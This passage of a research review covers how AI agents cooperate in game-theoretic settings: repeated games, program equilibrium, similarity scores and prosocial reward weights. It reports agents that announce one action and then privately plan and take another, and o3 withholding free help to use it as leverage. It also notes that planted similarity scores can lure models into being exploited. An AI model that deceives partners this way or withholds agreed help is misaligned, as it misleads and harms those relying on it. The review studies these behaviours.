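They conclude that the effect of repetition does not depend on δ, but all three values they tested are well above 1/2, the threshold given by the game's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. An agent that calculated perfectly could play the same way at each of them. Testing whether the models take δ into account would require values below the threshold, such as 0.3 and 0.4. The results for reputation are harder to reconcile with the theory, since cooperation was highest when future rounds were least likely.

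### Selection among models

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated replicator dynamics, with and without the mechanisms, to see what would happen if users moved to the models that earned more. Without a mechanism, the average fell from 0.072 to 0.021. With repetition, it rose from 0.587 to 0.992, and it reached 1.000 with mediation and 0.999 with contracts. They did not run this simulation for reputation, because payoffs under that mechanism depend on a whole mixture of partners.

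A simple case shows how repetition can reverse the direction of selection. Take a population in which a share x plays grim trigger and the rest always defect, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.8. The average payoffs per round are:

- grim trigger: 2x + 0.8(1 − x)
- always defect: 1.4x + 1(1 − x)

Grim trigger earns more than defection if its share, x, is above 1/4, and it then spreads until everyone plays it. Below 1/4, the defectors take over. The outcome therefore depends on the starting population. *CoopEval* started with several models that already reciprocated well, but in a market that began with a large majority of defectors, the same process could lead to universal defection.

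The simulation also leaves out new entrants. It changes only the shares of six models with fixed behaviour, so no developer can train a seventh to exploit the winners, for example by defecting only when it expects its partner to forgive. The 0.992 is therefore good evidence that the more cooperative of these six models do well when they play each other, but weak evidence that cooperation would survive in a market open to new models.

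### One conversation before the game

The models in *CoopEval* couldn't talk to each other in the repeated games. Non-binding talk leaves defection dominant in a single prisoner's dilemma, but in a repeated game it can help players settle on one of the many equilibria.

Anwar and Georgalos tested this with 234 people, most of whom played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-5.2. The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0, and δ was 0.8, far above the threshold of 0.35 for sustaining cooperation. Without chat, people cooperated in only 49% of rounds. One chat before the first round raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to 85%.

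A likely reason is that GPT-5.2 left little to renegotiate. It cooperated in the first round of at least nine games out of ten, and when cooperation broke down, the person had nearly always defected first. Its play looked most like tit-for-tat, although it punished defections for longer than people did.

In a further treatment, people chatted with another person before every round. They cooperated about 8 percentage points less than people who chatted with the AI, a difference at the edge of statistical significance that faded in the later games. The most common strategy was tit-for-tat with a human partner and unconditional cooperation with the AI, each at 40%. These strategies are hard to tell apart because cooperation was so frequent, but if the estimates are right, many people would not have retaliated if the AI had defected. People kept nearly all their promises to cooperate but carried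 out only about half of their threats to punish.

The experiment kept δ fixed, so it can't show whether GPT-5.2 cooperated because of future payoffs. It does show that a predictable, reciprocating agent can be a good partner for people.

### Announcements that agents don't keep

GPT-5.2 was much less reliable in a different setting. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five agents play each of six games for ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The table gives the lowest and highest rates at which agents broke their announcements in groups that used a single model.

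| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (weakest link) | 96.7% (diner's dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (weakest link) | 61.9% (volunteer's dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (tragedy of the commons) | 98.6% (El Farol bar) |

In the weakest-link game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so an agent gains little by misleading the others. In the diner's dilemma, the agents split a restaurant bill, and each is tempted to order the expensive meal at the others' expense. In the cases with the most broken announcements, the agents had already described the deviation in their private plans more than 90% of the time.

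Agents can also break an announcement by cooperating. In the diner's dilemma, Llama agents broke their word about as often as GPT-5.2 agents, but they did it by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. They averaged 2.99 points, close to the 3 points for full cooperation. The GPT-5.2 agents all ordered the expensive meal and got 2 points.

Repetition reduced deception in some games. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude broke nearly all their announcements in the first round but at most about a tenth of them by the end. In the volunteer's dilemma, where one agent has to make a sacrifice or everybody loses, GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements rose from 10% to over 30%. It may have learned that somebody else would volunteer.

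In groups that mixed models, some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as empty talk. This created payoff differences in the first round that lasted through all ten rounds. Talk may therefore work less well between agents from different developers than it did between GPT-5.2 and people.

### Longer memory

The folk theorem usually assumes that players remember everything that happened. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much memory helps by varying how many past rounds agents could see, from none to 80. Copies of seven openly available models played repeated versions of the four dilemmas from *CoopEval* for up to 500 rounds. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round and told the agents to aim for long-term rewards. The table shows cooperation rates for some cases where longer memory had a large effect, with one exception for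 comparison.

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 92% | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prisoner's dilemma | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0% | 75% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Scout, public goods | 4% | 83% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 12B, trust game | 1% | 51% | 10% |

Equilibrium reasoning would predict the increase in cooperation from no history to two rounds, since agents can't punish past actions they can't see. It would not predict the later decline, because an agent with 80 rounds of history can ignore the older ones and use any strategy that works with two. Cooperation declined with longer memory in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or more in the other 10. In the prisoner's dilemma, longer memory hardly affected five of the seven models.

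The cause seems to be the content of the history rather than its length. If one agent defects and the other retaliates, both actions stay in view for the next 80 rounds and can prompt further retaliation. Liu and colleagues tested this in the trust game by replacing 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation, and cooperation largely recovered. Forgetting can thus have the same effect as forgiveness, although an agent that cooperates in response to a record of good behaviour is also just reciprocating.

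Asking for written reasoning often made the problem worse. With 80 rounds of history, Llama 3.3 cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 7% of the time with it in the game where the difference was largest. The content of the reasoning also seems to matter. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on public goods reasoning that emphasised long-term benefits. Its cooperation with 80 rounds of history then rose from 50% to almost 100% in the public goods game, and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which was not part of the training. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate regardless of the reasoning.

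### Small changes to the prompt

An agent that reasons about equilibrium should respond to instructions that change its goal, and many models do. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points" to their prompt, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to almost constant defection. When the prompt said "Be a saint", four of the five models always cooperated. The switch to defection is still odd, because permanent defection earns little against partners that would have reciprocated. In *CoopEval*, a similar instruction left most cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma intact. Its prompt stated a high δ and most models reasoned in writing, which may have helped them see that cooperation served the goal.

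The assigned attitude also matters when models write a strategy in advance. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), neutral strategies cooperated with each other between 88% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Aggressive strategies did so at most 8% of the time for three of the four models, and 41% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Changes in cooperation are harder to explain when the prompt changes but the agents' goal does not. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told agents that they were strategic players who wanted the highest payoff. They presented this description as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table, keeping the meaning the same. When two GPT-5.2 agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was 76 percentage points lower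 with the list than with the prose. The format shifted cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but by only 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2.

The prompt's format also mattered when GPT-5.2 played against a program that always cooperated. It earned 2 points more per round with the table than with the prose, which is exactly the difference between always exploiting such a partner and never doing so. Responding to the format could be defensible when two copies play each other, because repeated games can have many equilibria and the copies might use an irrelevant detail of their shared prompt, such as its layout, to settle on one. That defense doesn't apply here, because defecting in every round is the only best response to a program that always cooperates.

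## Can agents be built to cooperate by recognising one another?

Designers can build agents that cooperate even in a single round if each agent can check how the other will decide. Short programs can do this by comparing, analysing or running each other's code. Large neural networks are much harder to check, but many language models cooperate if the prompt describes the other agent as similar to them. Some do so even when the similarity score in the prompt is random noise.

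### Programs that read each other

In a repeated game, players can punish a defection only in later rounds. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, analysed games in which they can react within the same round. Each player submits a program to play on their behalf, and each program can read the other's text before choosing an action. Suppose that both players in a one-round prisoner's dilemma submit this program:

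- If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate.
- Otherwise, defect.

The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing only their own program, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. Defecting is still the dominant action, but a player can't switch to it without changing the text that the other program reads.

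This threat works even if the players have no patience, whereas grim trigger requires a δ of at least 1/2 with these payoffs. It also doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to punish, because the players can't revise their programs after submitting them.

Tennenholtz extends the method to any one-shot game. The shared program lists a target strategy for each player and, for each possible deviator, the strategies the others use to hold it to its minmax payoff. If one player's program text differs, the other programs punish that player with those strategies. The result is a folk theorem for games played once. The payoffs available in program equilibrium are exactly those that players can produce by choosing their actions independently (at random if necessary) and that give each player at least its minmax payoff.

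The independence requirement makes the theorem narrower than the one for repeated games. Suppose two players get 2 and 1 if both pick the first of two options, 1 and 2 if both pick the second, and nothing if they differ. With a shared coin toss they can average 1.5 each, but if each randomises alone, the most they can get with equal payoffs is 0.75 each. In the prisoner's dilemma the requirement makes no difference, and the surplus of equilibria is as large as before. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium. A program that always cooperates and one that cooperates half the time are also in equilibrium if each defects against any unexpected text, and their owners get 1 and 2.5 respectively.

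Exact matching is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that changing a comment is enough to turn cooperation into defection, even though comments don't affect what a program does. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, Oesterheld gives the example of a programmer who writes "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". This is the matching rule in other words, but the two versions would defect against each other. Players can avoid this by agreeing on a text beforehand, but that is difficult for programmers who work separately and at different times.

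Looser checks of an opponent's code are easy to cheat. As Oesterheld remembers it, many programs in an early tournament searched the opponent's code for particular words, and the winner included those words but defected.

### Cooperation by proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, within ordinary arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If the other program always defects, no such proof exists (assuming arithmetic proves only true statements), so FairBot defects too.

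When two FairBots meet, each one's action depends on what it can prove about the other's. The outcome of this circular dependence follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Under the theorem, if a formal system that includes arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

The proof uses a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then P is true". Suppose L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable, and the two together give a proof of P. By assumption, P is true if it is provable. So if L is provable, P is true. This conclusion is L itself, so the system has proved L, and P follows.

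For two FairBots, which may be written quite differently, the argument runs as follows:

1. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates, and B the statement that the second does.
2. By design, the first program cooperates if B is provable, and the second cooperates if A is provable.
3. Suppose that "A and B" is provable. Then A and B are each provable, so both programs cooperate. In other words, if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
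4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is therefore provable. Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

The outcome depends on the programs' design. If two programs each cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect, both will defect, by the same argument with "defect" in place of "cooperate".

FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, so its owner scores one point less than it would by defecting against them. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program defects against an unconditional defector. FairBot and PrudentBot both pass this second test, but an unconditional cooperator fails it. The proof requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent, which arithmetic can't prove about itself, so PrudentBot uses a slightly stronger system for this test.

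A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. Barasz and colleagues note that a version checking all proofs up to some length still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough, but such searches are very inefficient.

### Cooperation by simulation

A program could instead run the other program and copy what it does. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another one and neither program ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this by having the program cooperate immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, the program simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move.

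When two such programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without starting another simulation, and every program above it copies that cooperation, so both players always cooperate. With ε = 0.05, a decision takes 20 program runs on average.

To check that this is an equilibrium, suppose a player submits a program that cooperates with probability c. The simulating program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c. In the running prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2, so the first player's payoff is

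1 − c + 2[ε + (1 − ε)c] = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)c.

This rises with c as long as ε is below 1/2. With ε = 0.05, a player who always defects gets 1.1 and a player who always cooperates gets 2. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, which also starts by cooperating and then copies the other player. The threshold is the same too, because 1 − ε acts as the discount factor and has to exceed 1/2.

| Program | Against a reworded copy of itself | Against an unconditional defector | Against an unconditional cooperator |
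|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Simulation, ε = 0.05 | Cooperates | Cooperates 5% of the time | Cooperates |

Agents can cooperate even when their programmers chose different methods. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines this case. A simulating program that meets FairBot is certain to cooperate if FairBot does, and FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the simulating program will. Löb's theorem applies again, so both cooperate.

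Simulation is harder with three players. If each program simulates both of the others, each simulation starts an average of 1.9 more at ε = 0.05, and the total grows without limit. Simulating one randomly chosen player avoids this, but it may not reveal whom to punish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example in which players 2 and 3 can each either provide 3 points to everyone or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can only move 3 points from one of them to the other. Each player gets 6 if all cooperate, while a lone defector gets 11, and the other two must act together to reduce the defector's payoff below 6. If player 1 sees player 2 defect in a simulation, player 2 may have defected first or may be punishing player 3.

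Cooper and colleagues prevent endless simulation by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many levels of simulation to run, so each program can reconstruct a whole imaginary history of play and then stop. Their programs can then achieve any feasible payoffs above the minmax level. They also prove that simulation without shared random numbers can't achieve everything that Tennenholtz's exact matching can.

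### When the program is a neural network

These results assume that agents can read or run one another's programs. A language model is a neural network with billions of numerical parameters, and Cooper and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to prove anything about what such a network will do. Agents could still easily check whether their files are identical, but this would allow cooperation only between agents with the same model version and instructions.

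One reply is that an agent can simulate another by running its network, without anyone having to understand the network. But companies would have to let rivals run their models with each agent's private instructions, perhaps twenty times per decision. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* also mentions long running times as a weakness of simulation. The simulated agent must also be unable to tell that it is in a simulation, or it could cooperate there and defect in the real game.

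Another reply is that the readable program can be simpler than the network. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld imagines a charity that publishes the code it uses to decide how much to give to other charities. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the programs could be prompts, which people write and language models interpret. A prompt is easy to read, but it doesn't determine what the model will do. As the previous section described, changing only the prompt's layout can make a cooperative agent defect. Any such scheme also needs a way to verify that the published program is the one running.

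### Similarity without readable code

Agents that can't inspect each other may still know that they are alike, for instance because they run on the same model. Suppose that the other agent's choice matches yours with probability q, whichever action you take. In the running prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoffs given each choice are:

- cooperate: 2q + 0(1 − q) = 2q
- defect: 1q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q

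Cooperating has a higher value than defecting if and only if q exceeds 3/4. At q = 0.9, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2.

This argument holds under evidential decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action with the highest expected payoff given that it takes that action. Cooperating is evidence that a similar agent will cooperate too. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action causes. Its choice doesn't affect the other agent's, so the other agent cooperates with some fixed probability p either way. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2p and defecting 1 + 2p, so defecting is better by 1 even if q is 100%.

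Supporters of the evidential view can point out that two copies that follow it get 2 each, while two copies that follow the causal view get 1 each. Supporters of the causal view can reply that either cooperating copy would have got 3 if it alone had defected. This disagreement matters less for a designer who decides how all the copies will behave, because that decision causes both copies' choices. The designer's position is similar to that of a model that guides many clients and includes the payoffs on both sides in its calculation. Program equilibrium also avoids the disagreement, because submitting a different program causes the other program to act differently.

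*Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) reprints a 1983 column in which Hofstadter makes this argument about people. He wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) as their single move against all nineteen others. In each pair, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a lone defector got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would receive $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

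Hofstadter reasoned that if logic determines the right answer, all rational players must reach the same one, just as two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 both get 39. The players then get $57 each if they all cooperate or $19 each if they all defect, so a rational player cooperates. Hofstadter called players who reason this way, and rely on each other to do so, superrational.

Hofstadter used the same sum to answer the objection that the other answers might already be in sealed envelopes, where one person's choice can't change them. A child who corrects 49 to 39 doesn't change what the other children wrote, but now has good reason to believe that they wrote 39.

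Fourteen of the twenty friends defected and received $43 each, while the six who cooperated received $15 each. One of the six had tossed a coin, and another didn't want to go on record as a defector. With Hofstadter's payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that the other player makes the same choice exceeds 5/7, or about 71%, but only 56% of the pairs of friends gave the same answer. The argument also doesn't show that identical reasoners will cooperate. If they all find the case for the dominant action convincing, they will all defect.

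### Language models and similarity scores

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how nine language models use information about similarity. They gave each model the payoffs of the running prisoner's dilemma, told it to maximise its own points, and said that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own. X ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, and each model answered ten times at each level.

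When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. As the similarity score rose from 0 to 100%, six models moved from always defecting to always cooperating: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-4o chose largely at random throughout, and GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but this fell back to zero at higher scores. In one answer at 100%, it reasoned that both agents would recognise defection as dominant.

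The score is ambiguous because it doesn't specify what the other agent does when it isn't acting similarly. If 70% is the chance that both agents make the same choice, defecting is better, by 1.6 to 1.4, and cooperating is better only when that chance is above 3/4. In the models' expected-payoff calculations, the other agent more often makes the same choice with probability s and otherwise defects. Cooperating is then worth 2s and defecting 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 1/2. The two thresholds coincide if the other agent copies you half the time and otherwise tosses a coin, since it then matches you three quarters of the time.

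Kundu and colleagues' equilibrium theory also gives a threshold of 1/2 here. An agent gains nothing by departing from mutual cooperation when s ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), the same fraction as for grim trigger. Under grim trigger the partner defects in later rounds, while a similar partner may defect in the same round.

Some of the models' behaviour fits such a calculation well. When Kundu and colleagues raised the payoff for mutual cooperation to 5 or 10 and kept the cost of cooperating at 1, the threshold fell to 20% or 10% respectively. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then almost always cooperated once the score reached 10% to 30%. In their written reasoning, the models mostly discussed their own payoffs and rarely the total for both players. Kundu and colleagues cite an evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 in which more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory.

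Other results are harder to attribute to reasoning. When the prompt gave the same information as a percentage of difference, Gemma cooperated only at 0% and Claude never cooperated. In a three-player public goods game, where the theoretical threshold is still 1/2, only Gemini cooperated at high rates. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told that a score existed but was unavailable.

In some trials, the score carried no information because the prompt attributed it to random coin tosses or die rolls assigned to each agent. Most worryingly, Gemini and Claude still cooperated more as the score rose. These scores had little effect on DeepSeek and Gemma, but they still cooperated in about 25% and 67% of cases, respectively, when the score was 100%. Anyone who can put a number in the prompt could therefore get some models to cooperate with an agent that will exploit them.

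Kundu and colleagues then calculated real scores for pairs drawn from five of the models. They either counted how often two models gave the same answers on a test, or had one model read the other's answers and reasoning and judge the similarity. The table shows the average payoffs when the models played with these scores, where 1 is the payoff for mutual defection and 2 is the payoff for mutual cooperation.

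| Test | Score from matching answers | Score from the models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Decision theory questions | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 1.02 | 1.62 |

In the last row, cooperation depended heavily on how similarity was measured. The models' answers to the expert questions differed so much that they nearly always defected, but when they judged similarity themselves, they rated each other as alike and often cooperated. A high score can also mislead a model about how its partner will play. GPT-5.4 mini, one of the five models, always defects, yet its scores with the others were mostly high, and a partner that cooperates because of such a score gets nothing.

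Kundu and colleagues rank the best answer-matching score just above mediators, but they compare a prisoner's dilemma result with averages over four games. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma alone, mediators and repetition both did better.

### Copies that defect together

Being alike helps agents only if matching each other's choices is useful. According to *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), models that know they face a copy of themselves can do better in games that reward matching, such as a stag hunt. When the agents need to do different things, the same knowledge can make the outcome worse, because nothing distinguishes one copy from the other.

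Hofstadter describes an extreme case in which twenty people can each send a telegram to claim a billion dollars, but nobody gets anything if two or more do. If they reason identically and don't randomise, they all send one or all stay silent, so nobody wins. Their best plan is for each to send a telegram with probability 1/20, which produces exactly one winner about 38% of the time.

Similar agents can also fail to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma itself. Anthropic had agents play a repeated version in which they could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic doesn't give the payoffs or the number of rounds, so it isn't clear whether they defected because the end was near. But if each agent defected to exploit the others, the plan could not have worked, because the others defected too. Copies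 that took their similarity into account would expect that if one defected, the others would as well. This would give them a reason to keep cooperating, at least if they reasoned evidentially.

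## How compatible must the agents' goals be?

Agents with different goals can cooperate, as long as some outcome is better for all of them than what each can secure alone. Cooperation requires less patience when each agent gives more weight to the group's result. But a shared goal does not guarantee cooperation. Some language models withhold free help from teammates even when instructed to maximise the group's revenue, and agents that all want to cooperate can still disagree about what counts as a fair deal.

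### From opposed goals to identical ones

If two agents have strictly opposed goals, whatever one gains the other loses. For example, if they divide 3 points in every round, one agent can average more than 1.5 only if the other averages less. In any such two-player game, the minmax payoffs add up to the total available (if players can randomise), so no outcome gives both players more than their minmax payoffs. Repetition can't help, however patient the agents are, because there is no joint gain that threats could sustain.

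If the agents have identical goals, no agent is tempted to defect, so they don't need threats to cooperate. They can still fail by choosing incompatible actions, and repetition helps mainly by giving them time to settle on a pattern. Hammond and colleagues classify failures among AI agents by the agents' incentives and treat miscoordination separately from conflict.

Most dilemmas lie in between. Suppose each agent gives a weight of 1 − w to its own payoff and w to the average payoff of the pair. In the running prisoner's dilemma, the outcomes are then worth:

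- 2 to each agent if both cooperate
- 1 to each agent if both defect
- 3(1 − w) + 1.5w = 3 − 1.5w to a lone defector
- 1.5w to a lone cooperator

As before, cooperation is dominant once an agent values the other agent's points more than half as much as its own, which on this scale means a w above 2/3.

Below 2/3, defection is still dominant in a single round, but grim trigger can sustain cooperation if

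δ ≥ (1 − 1.5w)/(2 − 1.5w).

The right-hand side falls from 1/2 at w = 0 to 1/3 at w = 1/3. The formula also covers agents that want each other to do badly, for which w is negative.

| Value to an agent of one point for the other | Weight w on the average | Lowest δ for steady cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | no finite value | impossible |
| −0.5 | −2 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
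| 0.33 | 1/2 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, each agent wants only to outscore the other. The points on offer are the same as before, but mutual cooperation and mutual defection now both end in a draw, so the agents have nothing to gain by cooperating.

*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) calculates how much weight players must put on the group's result in other games. Its measure is the smallest multiple of the total payoff that, added to each player's own payoff, makes the best total outcome a Nash equilibrium. For the prisoner's dilemma used as the running example, the multiple is 1, which corresponds to w = 2/3. For the traveller's dilemma, it is half of the bonus minus one, so a bonus of 2 requires a multiple of 0.5 and a bonus of 80 requires 39.5. This fits the result that students named lower prices when the penalty was large. But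 making the best outcome an equilibrium doesn't remove the other equilibria. In the traveller's dilemma, both players naming the lowest price remains an equilibrium whatever the multiple.

For the tragedy of the commons, Apt and Schäfer find that no finite multiple is enough. Suppose two agents share a pasture on which each unit of grazing is worth 1 minus the total grazing. Their combined payoff is highest when each grazes 0.25 units, which gives each a payoff of 0.125. An agent that raises its own grazing to 0.26 gains 0.0024, while the pair loses only 0.0001. The smaller the excess, the larger the agent's gain is relative to the pair's loss, so an agent that is at all selfish will take slightly too much.

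The damage can still be small. Two selfish agents would each graze 1/3 and get 0.111. At w = 2/3, they each graze about 0.286 and get 0.122, so about four fifths of the loss from selfish use is gone. When the selfishness level is infinite, then, the agents won't reach the exact optimum, but they may still get close to it.

### Training on a shared reward

Developers could try to raise w by rewarding each agent in training partly for the group's result. By this calculation, even a modest share may help if the agents will meet again. At δ = 0.4, two selfish agents can't sustain cooperation in the running game, but a w of about 0.22 makes it possible. For a single meeting, w would have to exceed 2/3.

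Agents in larger groups may need to put much more weight on the group's average reward before they contribute. In the public goods game where each contributed unit yields 1.5 units in total, contributing is dominant for three agents if that weight is above 0.75. With thirty agents the weight must exceed 0.98, because a contributor loses 0.95 units and raises the average by less than 0.02. If each contributed unit instead yields 0.5 units to every one of the thirty agents, a weight of 0.52 is enough. Sharing rewards is therefore most effective for goods that many agents can use at once.

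Sharing rewards has no effect if the agents' goals are strictly opposed, because the average payoff is then constant and adding it to each agent's reward doesn't change how the agent ranks its actions. An agent trained on a shared reward also may not value the group's result when it meets partners unlike those in training.

Another approach is to reward equal payoffs, but Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) found that this can encourage defection when agents have unequal opportunities. For example, if cooperation gives two agents 10 and 2 while defection gives them 2 each, a large enough penalty for inequality favours defection. Demir and colleagues instead judge fairness relative to the range of rewards open to each agent, and report that cooperation then emerges faster than with existing methods.

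### When prosocial agents do better

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, make a broader case for prosocial agents, which add a multiple of the group's total payoff to their own. They prove that every agent does better if all cooperate in the way that maximises the total than in any equilibrium among selfish agents, provided that:

- an agent that switches from defecting to cooperating always raises the total payoff;
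- every agent prefers everyone cooperating to everyone defecting;
- defecting is dominant for every agent.

The prisoner's dilemma meets all three conditions. The stag hunt fails the third, because cooperating is better there if the other player cooperates.

The proof is short because the conditions contain most of the result. The third condition implies that selfish agents all defect, and under the second, every agent prefers joint cooperation to joint defection. The second condition can easily fail. If joint cooperation gives two agents payoffs of 5 and 0.5, while joint defection gives them 1 each, cooperating raises the total but makes the second agent worse off.

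The theorem also doesn't show that an agent gains by being the only prosocial one. In the running example, an agent with w above 2/3 cooperates even with a partner that always defects. It gets 0 points while the partner gets 3, and it doesn't retaliate because that would lower their combined score. An agent with a w of 1/2 would still carry out the threat to defect, so it may be the safer design for meeting strangers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can cause a prosocial group to collapse, and suggest that agents could inspect one another's code before cooperating.

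Huang and colleagues argue against relying on contracts because contracts can't specify some actions. Two agents might sign a contract to contribute to a software project, for example, but nobody can verify how hard each one works. Huang and colleagues prove that if there are situations where no available contract makes the best outcome an equilibrium, every contract leaves a loss on average. This follows almost directly from the assumption, so their experiments are more informative about how large the loss might be.

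In these experiments, five models played one-round games in which they could cooperate or defect, with high or low effort. Contracts could cover cooperation but not effort. One set of agents was told to maximise their own payoff, another to maximise the group's total, and a third was given neither instruction. The table gives average scores out of 100 for achieving the highest total payoff in the prisoner's dilemma.

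| Contract | Selfish instruction | Neither instruction | Prosocial instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Agreed in words, not enforced | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Enforced by code | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |

Under enforced contracts, the selfish agents chose to cooperate 82% of the time, but often with low effort. The prosocial agents did almost perfectly without any contract, which is not very surprising, since their prompt told them to maximise the quantity that the score measures. The middle column, which covers agents without special instructions, is perhaps more useful for deployment. These agents mostly failed on their own but did well after agreeing on a contract, even an unenforceable one.

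In a fishing simulation based on GovSim, moving from the least to the most prosocial of six settings made the fish last about four months longer and raised the total catch. Enforced contracts didn't raise the catch compared with no contract. Agents tended to set catch limits too low and rarely renegotiated them, and selfish agents still tried to exceed the limit in 28% of rounds.

Huang and colleagues also estimated how prosocial the models are without instructions, based on the models' choices in simple games. The estimated multiple was 0.11 for GPT-5.4 and zero for GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemma 4 31B and Grok 4.1 Fast, all far below the 1 that the running prisoner's dilemma requires. GPT-4o's estimate was at least 4.1, but its choices were the most random, which makes this figure hard to interpret.

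### Help that costs nothing

Even a stated common goal doesn't ensure that agents help each other. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten copies of a model work together for 20 rounds. Each copy starts with a different share of 100 pieces of information and always has two tasks that each need four pieces. A public directory shows who holds what. Agents can request and send pieces without penalty, and a sender keeps its own copy.

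Sending a piece doesn't change the sender's own payoff, so an agent that gives any positive weight to the group's result has reason to help. The prompt told every agent to cooperate and maximise total revenue. A simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits tasks promptly completes about 204 tasks. Under identical instructions, OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of that total and the weaker o3-mini reached 50%.

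Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system requested every missing piece on the agents' behalf, so a low score suggested that agents did not share. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, so a low score suggested that agents did not ask for the right pieces or submit their work. The table gives results as a percentage of the program's.

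| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

By this test, o3 could do the work but mostly failed to share, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash shared but was poor at asking for information or submitting tasks. The agents' private notes, written before they acted, support this reading of o3. About 39% of o3's notes contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, and in one it described a piece as "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes.

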